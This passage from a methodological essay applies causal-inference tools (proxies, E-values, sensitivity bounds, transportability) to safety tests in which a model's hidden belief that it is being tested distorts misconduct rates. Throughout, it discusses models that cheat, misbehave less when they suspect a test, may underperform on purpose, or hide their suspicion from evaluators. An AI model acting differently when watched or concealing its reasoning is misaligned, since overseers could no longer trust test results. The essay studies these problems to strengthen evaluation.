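This works because, among runs that read the memo, the copy's answer is related to remarks and to misconduct only through the belief. When the answer changes from "not a test" to "test", the flag rate rises by 11.2 points and misconduct falls by 5.76 points, so each extra point on the flag rate corresponds to about half a point less misconduct. The flag rate is 33% among runs that read the memo and 22.5% overall. Lowering it by 10.5 points to match the overall rate adds 5.4 points to the 5.6% misconduct in those runs, which again gives 11.0%.

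The method rests on four conditions:

- The belief is the only thing that influences both reading the memo and misconduct, apart from anything the researchers measure and adjust for.
- Among runs with the same belief that treated the memo the same way, the copy's answer says nothing more about misconduct.
- Among runs with the same belief, remarks are no more common in runs that read the memo, or in runs where the copy says "test".
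- Both signs are related to the belief, and each can take at least as many values as the belief can.

Researchers can partly check the last condition. If the belief and both signs are yes-or-no variables, the two signs must be correlated both among the runs where the model read the memo and among those where it did not. Researchers can't test the other conditions directly, because they all involve the hidden belief.

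Apollo Research found that adding or removing remarks about testing can change covert behavior, so a remark may itself steer the model. A remark that does so could not serve as the sign V1. Miao and colleagues' method allows the sign V2 to have this effect, but Kuroki and Pearl's does not.

Two signs are not enough to show how the memo affects a model that believes the situation is real, which is the question that matters most for release. Answering it requires the misconduct rate for one value of the belief, which Miao and colleagues note does depend on the error rates. If the researchers knew that the judge flags 5% of runs without the belief, they could average the bridge over that rate and get a misconduct rate of 0.95 × 22.57% − 0.05 × 28.86% = 20% for those runs.

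With a third independent sign, researchers can estimate the missing error rates. Egami and Shin do this with three or more AI labels. Their method requires only that the labels' errors be unrelated among texts with similar measured features, such as difficulty. They suggest using models from different families and choosing each model's prompt at random. With more than three labels, researchers can also check the assumption about errors statistically.

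### When the factor changes the belief

The proximal method above requires that the factor does not cause the belief. In the original experiment, the threat does cause the belief, so the belief is a mediator. The same calculation would still produce +5.5 points, but this would no longer be an effect of interest. It averages over a population of runs in which the model holds the belief half the time, and that share depends on how many runs received the threat. If the researchers had put the threat in a quarter of the runs, the result would have been about +6.9 points.

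Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, extend the method to this case. The bridge stays the same, but the last step averages over V2 in one arm only. To find misconduct with the threat present and the belief as common as it would be without the threat, we use the flag rate from the arm without the threat, which is 12%:

mean of Y(1, B(0)) = 0.88 × 22.57 − 0.12 × 28.86 = 16.4%

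This matches the earlier mediation analysis, which assumed the belief was visible, so the natural direct and indirect effects are again +8.2 and −10.8 points.

An analyst who treated the judge's flag as the belief itself would instead get −1.6 and −1.0 points. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024) describes how errors unrelated to the outcome generally lead analysts to understate the indirect effect and overstate the direct one. Here the analyst would attribute most of the effect of suspicion to the threat itself, making a harmful direct effect look protective.

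The conditions are harder to meet when the belief is a mediator. Researchers must measure both signs after the threat, yet the threat must affect remarks only through the belief. That requirement may fail because a threat gives the model more to think about, and longer reasoning has more room for a remark. The usual assumptions of mediation analysis also apply, and measuring the belief better does not remove the bias that wary runs cause.

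### Choosing a pair of signs

A probe, the model's remarks and its answer to a later question are the obvious candidates, and each pair has a different weakness.

A probe and remarks may be too weakly related to correct for the belief. A low correlation alone does not rule out a correction, since the two signs in the memo example have a correlation of only 0.12 among the runs that read the memo. But Heidari and colleagues found little or no link between their probe and remarks, even when they read the activations at the end of the answer instead of before it.

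A weak sign makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the saved copy's answer is "test" in 15% of runs with the belief, instead of 60%, and still in 10% of runs without it. Among runs that read the memo, the flag rates for the two answers then differ by about 2 points instead of 11. This difference is the denominator in the solution for the bridge, so the standard error of the memo's effect rises from about 2.6 points to about 16. At that level, the usual formula for the standard error is unreliable. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids solving for a bridge by learning a summary of the signs that makes the groups comparable. That may help when there are many signs, but no method can recover information that the signs don't contain.

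The layout of the prompt may bias both a probe's reading and the answer to a later question. Devbunova showed that probes respond to layout, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used her prompts to ask models directly whether they were being tested. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's AUROC for recognizing tests fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts. It usually recognized tests with a benchmark layout, but it also mistook nearly all real messages with that layout for tests.

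When two signs of the belief share errors, they are more closely associated than their links to the belief alone would make them, so the correction is too small. In the memo example, the method adds 8.1 points to the raw difference of −2.6, giving an estimate of +5.5. If a shared response to layout doubled the association between the signs and changed nothing else, the method would add only about 4 points, giving an estimate of about +1.5.

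Researchers can avoid differences in layout by using the same prompt in every run. But this may also remove most of the useful variation, because Aranguri's results suggest that suspicion depends mostly on the prompt. They can instead use many prompts and adjust for their layout, as Egami and Shin do with features of texts.

If researchers ask the model whether it suspects a test in the same conversation where it remarked on being tested, its answer may depend on that remark and on what it has just done. They can avoid this by asking a copy of the model saved before either one. But both the remark and the answer still depend on the model's willingness to say what it suspects. A model that has learned to hide its suspicion may hide it in both places, and the two measurements would then share their largest source of error.

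The belief may also have more than two values, as the results of *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* suggest. Two yes-or-no signs can't correct for a belief with three values (no test, a test of ability, a test of boundaries). As a partial remedy, Miao and colleagues offer a way to check whether the factor has any effect. If the judge sorts remarks into three kinds that match the belief's values, the copy's answer can remain yes or no. The runs then fall into four groups, according to whether the model read the memo and how the copy answered. If the memo has no effect, differences in the mix of remarks should fully account for the differences in misconduct between the groups.

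### Signs taken from transcripts

Researchers will probably take their signs from text, since transcripts are what they have. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, studied this approach with hospital records. Their example compares two kinds of drug for blood clots when nobody has recorded whether the patient has an irregular heartbeat. They have language models infer the condition from doctors' and nurses' notes, and they identify four mistakes, all of which a safety researcher could easily make:

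- Treating one model's inference as if it were the condition itself. This is what researchers do when they adjust for a judge's flag.
- Using notes written after the treatment, which the treatment or its outcome may have influenced.
- Inferring both signs from the same note. Two AI judges reading one transcript would share any misleading phrase in it, even if they came from different companies.
- Using the same language model for both notes. This is valid in theory if the notes are independent given the condition, but the researchers found that they needed two different models in practice.

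They recommend taking two separate texts from before the treatment, such as nursing notes and heart scan reports, and using a different model for each. They also check the odds ratio between the two signs before going further. An odds ratio close to 1 suggests that at least one sign carries little information, and a very high one suggests that the signs share a source of error. In the memo example, the ratio is 1.7 among runs that read the memo and 3.8 among the others. The check can expose a bad pair of signs but can't prove that a pair is good, and researchers have to choose the upper limit for the ratio themselves.

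The mistake of using later text has been studied separately under the name *treatment leakage*. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, say it occurs when text depends on the treatment even among cases with the same value of the confounder. They had a language model write documents in which some paragraphs reflected a hidden confounder and others reflected the treatment. The treatment's true effect was 5.

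| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for the confounder | −2.3 |
| Adjustment using the full text | −7.0 |
| Adjustment after removing the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| Adjustment after also removing confounder paragraphs | −2.9 |

Daoud and colleagues found that adjusting for the full text gave a worse estimate than not adjusting at all. The text predicted almost perfectly who had received the treatment, so hardly any comparable cases were left. Removing the right paragraphs brought the estimate close to the truth, but the researchers knew which ones to remove because they had generated them.

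Suspicion and treatment may be impossible to separate in a transcript. If a model writes "this memo about replacing me looks staged", the sentence shows both that the model read the memo and that it suspects a test. Researchers studying the memo can look only at what the model wrote before it opened its mailbox. This doesn't work if the threat of replacement is in the opening prompt, because everything the model writes comes after it.

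Leakage can also ruin the correction that uses known error rates. Suppose the threat makes the model voice its suspicions more often, which raises the judge's sensitivity from 40% to 45%. Researchers who assumed a sensitivity of 40% in both arms would estimate that the threatened model misbehaves in 44% of the runs where it lacks the belief, when the true figure is 20%.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the effect should be zero, so any difference researchers find points to a problem. Negative controls are closely related to the signs used above, and *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) treats "negative control" as another name for a proxy.

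In the memo example, researchers could count how often the model asks for permission before it opens its mailbox. The memo can't affect this count. If the model already asks more often in the runs where it goes on to read the memo, the two groups of runs differed beforehand, and the raw comparison of misconduct is suspect. If the difference comes from the belief, the count could also serve as V2 in the bridge equation.

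To check a hint or a steering direction, researchers need a behavior that the belief should not affect. Suppose that steering the office model away from suspicion also makes it copy invoice numbers wrongly. The belief has no obvious bearing on copying numbers, so the steering has probably damaged something else, and its effect on misconduct becomes harder to interpret. Capability test scores are a riskier control, because a model that believes it is being tested may have a reason to do badly on purpose. The control task must also be hard enough that mild damage would cause errors.

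Researchers can also make a cosmetic change to the prompt that should not affect behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench in several framings. An academic framing changed average compliance by only 0.1 points, which suggests that adding text does not by itself make models more cautious. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. The first statement should strengthen the belief that they are being tested and the second should weaken it, so a change in that belief probably can't explain both drops. Perhaps each statement made the consequences of the answer more prominent.

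The same study included a control with 120 harmless prompts that were identical, character for character, across the compared conditions. Results differed by 0.14 points on average and by at most 0.83, so the testing software and the judge added little noise. Because the wording did not change, this control can't test whether a framing has side effects.

Purely cosmetic changes can be hard to find. QwQ-32B complied with harmful tasks far more often when Abdelnabi and Salem replaced real institutions with made-up ones such as "Test University". The name may have made the model suspect a test, but forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist is also less harmful.

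## How strong would the hidden belief have to be to overturn a finding?

In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers calculate how strongly the belief would have to influence their results to change the conclusion, then judge whether it could plausibly be that strong. They can do this even without a clean hint, a reliable steering direction or a pair of independent signs. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), the method is most useful when researchers know that a variable exists but could not measure it, which is the usual situation with a model's belief that it is being tested.

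### Cornfield's argument about smoking

Studies in the 1950s found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, so smoking itself might be harmless. Nobody could measure such a gene at the time.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in 1959, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009), by working out what the gene would have to be like. Suppose that smoking does nothing, that a share p1 of smokers and a smaller share p0 of non-smokers carry the gene, and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

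(1 + (g − 1) × p1) / (1 + (g − 1) × p0)

However large g is, this can't exceed p1 / p0. The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ninefold difference. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield and his colleagues as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

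Geneticists have since found a confounder of the kind Fisher supposed, but it is far too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe variants on chromosome 15 that affect both. Among people who smoke the same amount, two copies multiply the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7.

Historians disagree about how much the argument mattered. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the argument a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* holds that time trends were decisive, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and genes don't spread that fast.

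### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's condition looks at one link at a time. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine both links in one formula. It uses *risk ratios*, which divide the rate of something in one group by its rate in another. Let RR1 measure how unequally the hidden variable is spread between the two groups, and let RR2 be the largest factor by which it changes the outcome within a group. The hidden variable can then distort the observed risk ratio by at most

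RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1)

This *bounding factor* is smaller than either ratio. In one early study, the risk ratio for smoking and lung cancer was 10.73. A gene with RR1 and RR2 both equal to 10.73 would satisfy Cornfield's condition, but its bounding factor would be only 5.63, so smoking would still nearly double the risk (10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91).

VanderWeele and Ding later introduced the *E-value*, the smallest value that RR1 and RR2 could both have if the hidden variable explains the whole association. Setting the bounding factor equal to the observed ratio RR and solving gives

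E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the smoking study, this is about 21.

In the invented office experiment, misconduct occurs in 5.6% of runs with the threat and 8.2% of runs without it, a ratio of 0.68. For ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse, here 1.46, so the E-value is 1.46 + √(1.46 × 0.46), or about 2.3. A hidden variable with both ratios at 2.3 could account for all of the threat's apparent benefit. Sampling error weakens the finding further, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.49 to 0.95 and the E-value for 0.95 is only 1.3.

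Because the example is invented, we know that the belief is four times as common with the threat as without it (80% against 20%) and that it changes misconduct tenfold. The bounding factor is therefore 4 × 10 / 13 = 3.08, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.68 × 3.08 = 2.1. This means a threat that seems to reduce misconduct by a third might double it. It does double it in the example, so the actual bias is 2 / 0.68 = 2.93. The bias would reach 3.08 if the model lacked the belief in every run without the threat and in a quarter of the runs with the threat.

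Under the same formula, the weaker one link is, the stronger the other must be. If RR1 is 4, the belief must change misconduct at least 8.2-fold to hide a doubling. If RR1 is below 2.93, no effect on misconduct is large enough to hide it.

RR1 is easy to get wrong when a model usually suspects a test. When the observed ratio is below 1, RR1 is the largest factor by which any state of the hidden variable is more common without the threat than with it. In the example, that state is the absence of the belief, found in 80% of runs without the threat and 20% of runs with it, so RR1 is again 4. But suppose the model holds the belief in 90% of runs without the threat and 98% with it. The belief is only 1.09 times as common with the threat, which suggests little bias, but its absence is five times as common without the threat (10% against 2%), so RR1 is 5. If misconduct is ten times as common when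 the model doesn't hold the belief, this difference biases the result by a factor of 1.6.

### When the threat causes the belief

Ding and VanderWeele had confounders in mind, whereas a randomized threat makes the belief a mediator. Their inequality still holds, because it compares the observed ratio with the ratio that would result if the belief were equally common in both groups:

Σ P(Y | A = 1, b) × P(b) / Σ P(Y | A = 0, b) × P(b), summing over the values b of the belief

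The calculation uses only rates and shares, so it is the same whether the belief affects the factor or the factor affects the belief, but the interpretation differs. In the second version of the office experiment, the belief influences whether the model reads the memo, so making the belief equally common with and without the memo removes confounding. Misconduct is then 11.0% with the memo and 5.5% without it, and the ratio of 2 is the memo's effect.

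If the threat is randomized, the observed 0.68 is an unbiased estimate of its total effect in the test. The small E-value is a reason to doubt only the further claim that the threat would reduce misconduct if it did not also arouse suspicion.

The result applies to a model without the belief only if the threat multiplies misconduct by the same factor whether or not the belief is present. It does in the example, but it may not in other experiments. The runs with and without the belief must also be alike in other respects, or the analysis must count any other differences, such as wariness, as part of the hidden variable.

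### Robustness values for regression

Many researchers analyze their results with linear regression, for which Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a *robustness value* in 2020. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that their method describes a hidden variable by two shares, each between 0 and 1. One is the share of the variation in the factor under study that the hidden variable explains, after allowing for everything the researchers measured. The other is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains. The robustness value is the smallest share that, if it applied to both, would reduce the estimate to zero:

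RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is the size of the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. In the memo version of the office experiment, the estimate of −2.6 points has a t-statistic of about −2.3 with 1,998 degrees of freedom. That gives f = 0.051 and a robustness value of 5%.

The belief explains 36% of the variation in whether the model reads the memo, and 4.6% of the remaining variation in misconduct. One share is far above 5% and the other slightly below it, so the robustness value alone doesn't settle whether the belief could overturn the result. The full formula does:

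bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √(R²Y × R²A / (1 − R²A))

With R²A = 0.36, R²Y = 0.046 and a standard error of 1.13 points, the bias is 8.1 points. Removing it changes the estimate from −2.6 to the correct +5.5.

A belief that cuts misconduct tenfold can explain only 4.6% of the variation in misconduct, because misconduct is rare and most of its variation from run to run is chance. Researchers who study rare behavior should therefore not assume that the belief must explain a large share of the variation to matter. Nor should they dismiss a robustness value of a few percent as easily met, since reaching it may take a powerful confounder. *Long Story Short* (2021) reports robustness values of about 1% and 2% for an analysis of how demand responds to price, and describes it as plausible that unmeasured differences in income could overturn the results.

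### A visible cue as a yardstick

A number such as 2.3 or 5% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the common solution of comparing the hidden variable with variables that researchers measured.

Zhang and Small illustrate this with a study in which women who had lost a sibling in their youth completed 0.52 fewer years of education. The sibling's disability, which the study did not record, might have affected both the death and the surviving sister's schooling. Having a mother who gave birth as a teenager, which the study did record, was associated with 0.23 fewer years. If the sibling's disability mattered no more than that, it could not explain all of the 0.52-year difference. After allowing for sampling error, though, the comparison was inconclusive.

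In a safety test, a visible cue is the natural benchmark for the strength of the hidden belief. In the office experiment, implausible email addresses lowered misconduct from 8.2% to 6.4%, or 1.8 points. The memo seemed to lower it by 2.6 points, so researchers might be reassured that the belief would need about one and a half times the effect of the email addresses to explain the result.

A cue that works only through the belief understates the belief's own effect, so the cue's effect is a minimum. The addresses, for example, created the belief in only 20% of runs, where it lowered misconduct by 9 points. To turn the minimum into an estimate, researchers need to know how far the cue shifted the belief. A cue that also affects behavior directly could overstate the belief's effect instead.

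Published experiments can also suggest how large the belief's effect might be. In peralice's honeypot, one line about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, roughly a factor of five. If the belief had an effect that large in another experiment, and runs without the belief were twice as common in one arm as in the other, it could bias the risk ratio by a factor of up to 1.7. But the same line barely affected Fable 5.1, so an estimate from one model may not apply to another.

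*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that the relative importance of observed and unobserved variables can be defined in many ways, and that each definition leads to a different robustness check. Researchers who choose the definition after seeing the results can make almost any finding look more solid than it is.

### Objections to E-values

The E-value depends only on the observed ratio, so it contains no information about the hidden variable or the quality of the study. Two office experiments with a ratio of 0.68 have the same E-value even if one used a convincing company mailbox and the other labeled every file "test".

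Zhang and Small show that the size of an effect can be misleading. In 1976 Cameron and Pauling reported that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with about 50 for similar patients who did not. Hidden differences between the groups would have had to add 100 days of life to explain even the lower end of the confidence interval. But the comparison ignored the stage of the disease, and randomized trials later found no benefit. Another study, of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash, found an effect on depression that a hidden difference of 6 percentage points could have made statistically insignificant. Zhang and Small find this result more credible because the study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, and being in such a crash is largely a matter of chance.

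A safety test that never measures the belief is closer to the vitamin C study, because the analysis omits the variable most likely to explain the result. Even a large E-value therefore offers little reassurance.

Critics also worry that researchers calculate E-values mainly to reassure readers. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions.

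*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, co-written by VanderWeele, responds that researchers who report an E-value should also give the E-value for the confidence interval, name the confounders they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the effects of measured variables. For the office experiment, that means reporting 1.3 alongside 2.3, naming the belief as the confounder, and comparing both figures with the effects of known cues.

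Another objection is that the E-value gives both links the same strength, which may not be true of any real variable. Ding and VanderWeele prefer a table covering many pairs of RR1 and RR2, including extreme ones. They also qualify the "without assumptions" in their title. Calculating how strong a confounder would have to be requires no assumptions, but claiming that the real confounder is weaker than that does.

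The bounding factor may also be too pessimistic because it describes the worst case. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers a method with one fewer parameter and sometimes tighter bounds.

### How bad could behavior without the belief be?

Developers often report a single rate of misconduct with no comparison between arms. A simpler calculation then gives the worst case. Let m be the observed rate, p the share of runs with the belief, and m0 and m1 the rates in runs without and with it. Then

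m = (1 − p) × m0 + p × m1

The rate m0 is highest if all the misconduct happened in runs without the belief (m1 = 0), so it is at most m / (1 − p), and never more than 1. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs.

| Share of runs with the belief | Highest possible rate in runs without it | Highest possible rate if no run had the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 43% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 20% | 92% |
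| 98% | 100% | 100% |

The limits in the last column are for a different question and are much higher. Runs without the belief may be unusual, perhaps because the model was less attentive or the prompt less strange, so they may not show how the model would have behaved in the other runs without the belief. If it would have misbehaved in every run where the belief held it back, the overall rate would be m + p. That case is extreme, but ruling it out requires assuming something about how similar the two kinds of run are.

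In the office experiment, the misconduct rate in runs without the belief could be at most 28% with the threat and 10.25% without it. The true rates are 20% and 10%. Without further assumptions, the threat's effect in these runs could be anywhere from −10.25 to +28 points. If the researchers assume that the belief never makes misconduct more common, the rates in these runs must be at least as high as the observed rates, which narrows the range to −4.7 to +19.8 points. But Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag runs suggest that some models may behave worse when they think nothing is at stake, so this assumption needs support for each model.

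A model's belief that it is being tested can also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If a model never misbehaves in 300 runs, researchers can rule out misbehavior rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. But if the model believed it was being tested in all but 30 of those runs, they can rule out only rates above about 10% for runs without that belief.

Using a published awareness score as p would be a mistake. Claude Mythos 5.2's 43% counts only audits in which awareness seemed to shape a choice, so the model may have believed it was being tested in many more. If the true share were 90%, the limit for a model with 2% misconduct would be 20% instead of 3.5%. The published score is also not a perfect measure of the belief's influence. Such a measure would be more useful here than p, because a run that the belief did not influence already shows what the model does without it.

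Even if m0 were known exactly, it would describe behavior in staged scenarios that the model took for real. Staged scenarios contain more temptation than ordinary work, and the ones a model takes for real may be the least dramatic, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower than m0.

### A model that always assumes a test

If a model believes in every run that it is being tested, p is 1 and the formula for m0 divides by zero. There are no runs without the belief, so the model's misconduct rate in such runs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. More transcripts would not narrow that range, and neither would adjustment, reweighting or proxies, because all three methods need some runs without the belief.

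Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) define it for studies of how one feature of a text, such as humor, affects readers. Whatever the rest of the text is like, the feature must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent. They also note that accounting for more of the surrounding text reduces bias from omitted variables but worsens overlap, because some texts are then almost certain to have the feature or almost certain to lack it.

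The same problem can affect a test in which only half of the runs contain the belief. If suspicion depends mostly on the prompt, as Aranguri's results suggest, then in the extreme case half of the prompts would always arouse it and the other half never would. No prompt would produce both kinds of run, even though the overall share would be 50%. Researchers could then observe the model without the belief only on the prompts that never arouse suspicion, and these may be the prompts least likely to lead the model to misbehave. Researchers should therefore check whether each prompt or type of prompt produces both kinds of run, as well as checking the overall share.

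A regression will often produce an estimate anyway, by extending a trend beyond the data. If all runs have awareness scores between 7 and 10, for example, a straight line fitted to them will still predict a rate of misconduct at a score of 0. That prediction depends on the assumption that the line stays straight below 7, where there are no runs.

To obtain real evidence, researchers have to create runs without the belief, through more realistic scenarios, hints or steering.

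### Pushing subjects both ways

Economists can use experiments to put bounds on demand effects. Randomization doesn't prevent these effects, because the treatment can change what people think the researcher hopes to find. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) gives the example of someone who would naturally share $4 out of $10 with a stranger. He gives $5 if one version of the instructions makes him think the experimenter wants generosity, and nothing if another makes him think she wants selfishness. The experiment then finds a $5 effect when the true effect is zero.

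Their solution is to push the guess deliberately in both directions. Some participants read that the researchers expect people given these instructions to invest more than they normally would, while others read that they expect them to invest less. A stronger version says "You will do us a favor if you" invest more, or less. Behavior free of such guesses should lie somewhere between the two groups. Let Y⁺(a) and Y⁻(a) be average behavior under the upward and downward push, with the factor set to a. The factor's effect then lies between

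Y⁻(1) − Y⁺(0) and Y⁺(1) − Y⁻(0)

De Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants. Mild pushes in opposite directions moved behavior apart by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and strong ones by 0.6. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without pay for each point. With the mild pushes, the effect of pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the strong ones, it lay between 0.23 and 1.21, which is still above zero, so the finding that pay increases effort held.

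The method requires that people on average move in the direction of the push. When participants played the same game before and after a strong push, about 65% moved with it, 30% didn't change and 5% moved against it. The push must also outweigh any hint already present in the experiment. De Quidt and colleagues note that this can fail if participants are used to second-guessing experimenters and ignore what they are told.

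Researchers could try the same design on a model by telling it that they expect agents to break the rules more often, or less often, than usual. This might put bounds on how much the model's guesses about the purpose of a test distort the results. But the statement also reveals that there is a test, so it can't put bounds on what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. The strong version, which asks the model to break a rule as a favor, would be worse, since a model that complies is arguably following instructions.

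The alternative is to change the belief itself, with one hint that the situation is a test and another that it is real. The original method's logic fails here. A person with no guess about the experimenter's wishes is in the middle, between someone pushed up and someone pushed down. A model that believes the situation is real is at one end of the range, and a hint that only weakens its suspicion won't move it to that end. In the office experiment with the threat, suppose that announcing a test raises the belief from 80% to 100% of runs, which lowers misconduct to 2%, and that a hint of real use reduces the belief to 30%, which raises misconduct to 14.6%. The true rate without the belief is 20%, outside the range of 2% to 14.6% that the two hints produce.

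The hint of real use would therefore have to remove the belief in almost every run, and researchers would need a reliable measure of the belief to confirm that it did. They would also have to check that neither hint backfires.

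## Do results from tests carry over to real use?

Even if researchers could remove the model's belief that it is being tested from every run, they would learn only how the model behaves in staged situations that it takes for real. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave in deployment, where the tasks, users, tools and stakes also differ from those in a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem "eval-deployment mismatch". In its example, a model designs a company's security systems in a test and believes the job is real. If the developer then uses the model in a different cybersecurity setting, the test may still predict its behavior poorly.

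### When an effect carries over

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) ask when researchers may apply an effect measured in an experiment to a new population that they can only observe, a problem they call *transportability*. Their method starts with a causal diagram that marks every variable that may work differently in the two populations. The rules of causal algebra then determine whether and how the experiment's results can be combined with observations from the new population. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three simple cases, each of which has a counterpart in safety testing.

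In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic is, such as age. Researchers take the effect at each age from the experiment and average these effects, weighting each by how common that age is in the new population. In the invented office experiment, the threat adds 10 percentage points of misconduct when the model takes the situation for real. Suppose it adds 18 points when the agent has administrator rights and 2 points when it doesn't, and half of the test runs grant these rights. If only 5% of real agents have them, the threat adds 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.8 points in real use. The test overstates the effect more than threefold, even though the model takes the situation for real in both cases.

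The populations may also differ in how the factor changes some intermediate variable, such as the belief. The formula is then

misconduct in real use = Σ P(Y | a, b) × P*(b | a), summing over the values b of the belief

where P comes from the test and P* from real use. The 14.6% calculated earlier, for an office where real threats make the model suspect a test 30% of the time, is an example. Researchers would have to measure how common the belief is in real use, with the same imperfect signs they have in tests. The formula also assumes that runs with and without the belief are otherwise alike.

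In the remaining case, testing and real use differ only in how an observed sign, such as a remark about being tested, depends on the model's hidden belief. For example, a model might reason at greater length in real use and so mention tests more often, even though it suspects a test equally often in both settings. The test result then applies to real use without adjustment, and reweighting it by how often the model mentions tests would introduce an error.

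*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever one exists. Sometimes no formula exists, for instance when an unmeasured factor makes the model respond differently to real users. The procedure also relies on the diagram, so researchers must already know where a test and real use may differ.

### Agents that did worse in tests

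The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares agents' behavior in evaluations and in production. Hsu and Arnesen studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide how to respond. They define the gap as the difference between a model's performance on an evaluation and its performance on production decisions that test a comparable distinction. For example, both might test whether an agent can tell a restriction it must respect from an obstacle it may work around.

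All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, and for some the gap was substantial. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was for.

To find out whether such ideas affect behavior, Hsu and Arnesen changed what the models were told. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one changed it substantially, in opposite directions. This fits the finding in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* that compliance depends on what a model thinks the user is testing, and is further evidence against treating a model's belief that it is being tested as a single yes-or-no variable.

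The models may already have recognized the evaluations, so their lack of response to the announcement does not show that the belief is harmless. The result also does not hold everywhere. *WARP* found that an explicit evaluation cue cut the success rate of attacks on browser agents by 10.9 points on one benchmark, while an unrelated cue of the same length did not.

Production decisions matched to evaluation decisions may still differ from them in difficulty. Evaluation designers tend to look for difficult cases, and harder cases would lower the success of all six models whether or not any of them suspected a test. Difficulty might also explain why the largest gaps came with the most mistaken ideas about the objective, because a confusing scenario could cause both the mistake and the failure. With only six models, the pattern could also easily arise by chance.

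The experiment on objectives avoids this problem because it changes the stated objective within the evaluation. But it doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from mistaken guesses. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of production decisions and 75% of evaluation decisions, it guesses the wrong objective in 30% of evaluation runs, and a wrong guess lowers its success rate by 20 percentage points. Wrong guesses then account for 0.30 × 20 = 6 points of the 15-point gap, and something else must explain the other 9. The experiment may also overstate the effect of a guess, because naming the objective can act as an instruction.

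### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can avoid matching by testing a new model on situations that arose in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation only up to that message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehavior, and the rates of misbehavior serve as forecasts. After the release, the researchers check the forecasts by grading real traffic in the same way.

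They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use them to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories ranged from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards with an improved method but before looking at the real rates.

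The typical forecast was fairly close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Across three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91.

That correlation would be high even for a crude forecast, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 such categories,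 but a developer can't tell which categories those are until after the release.

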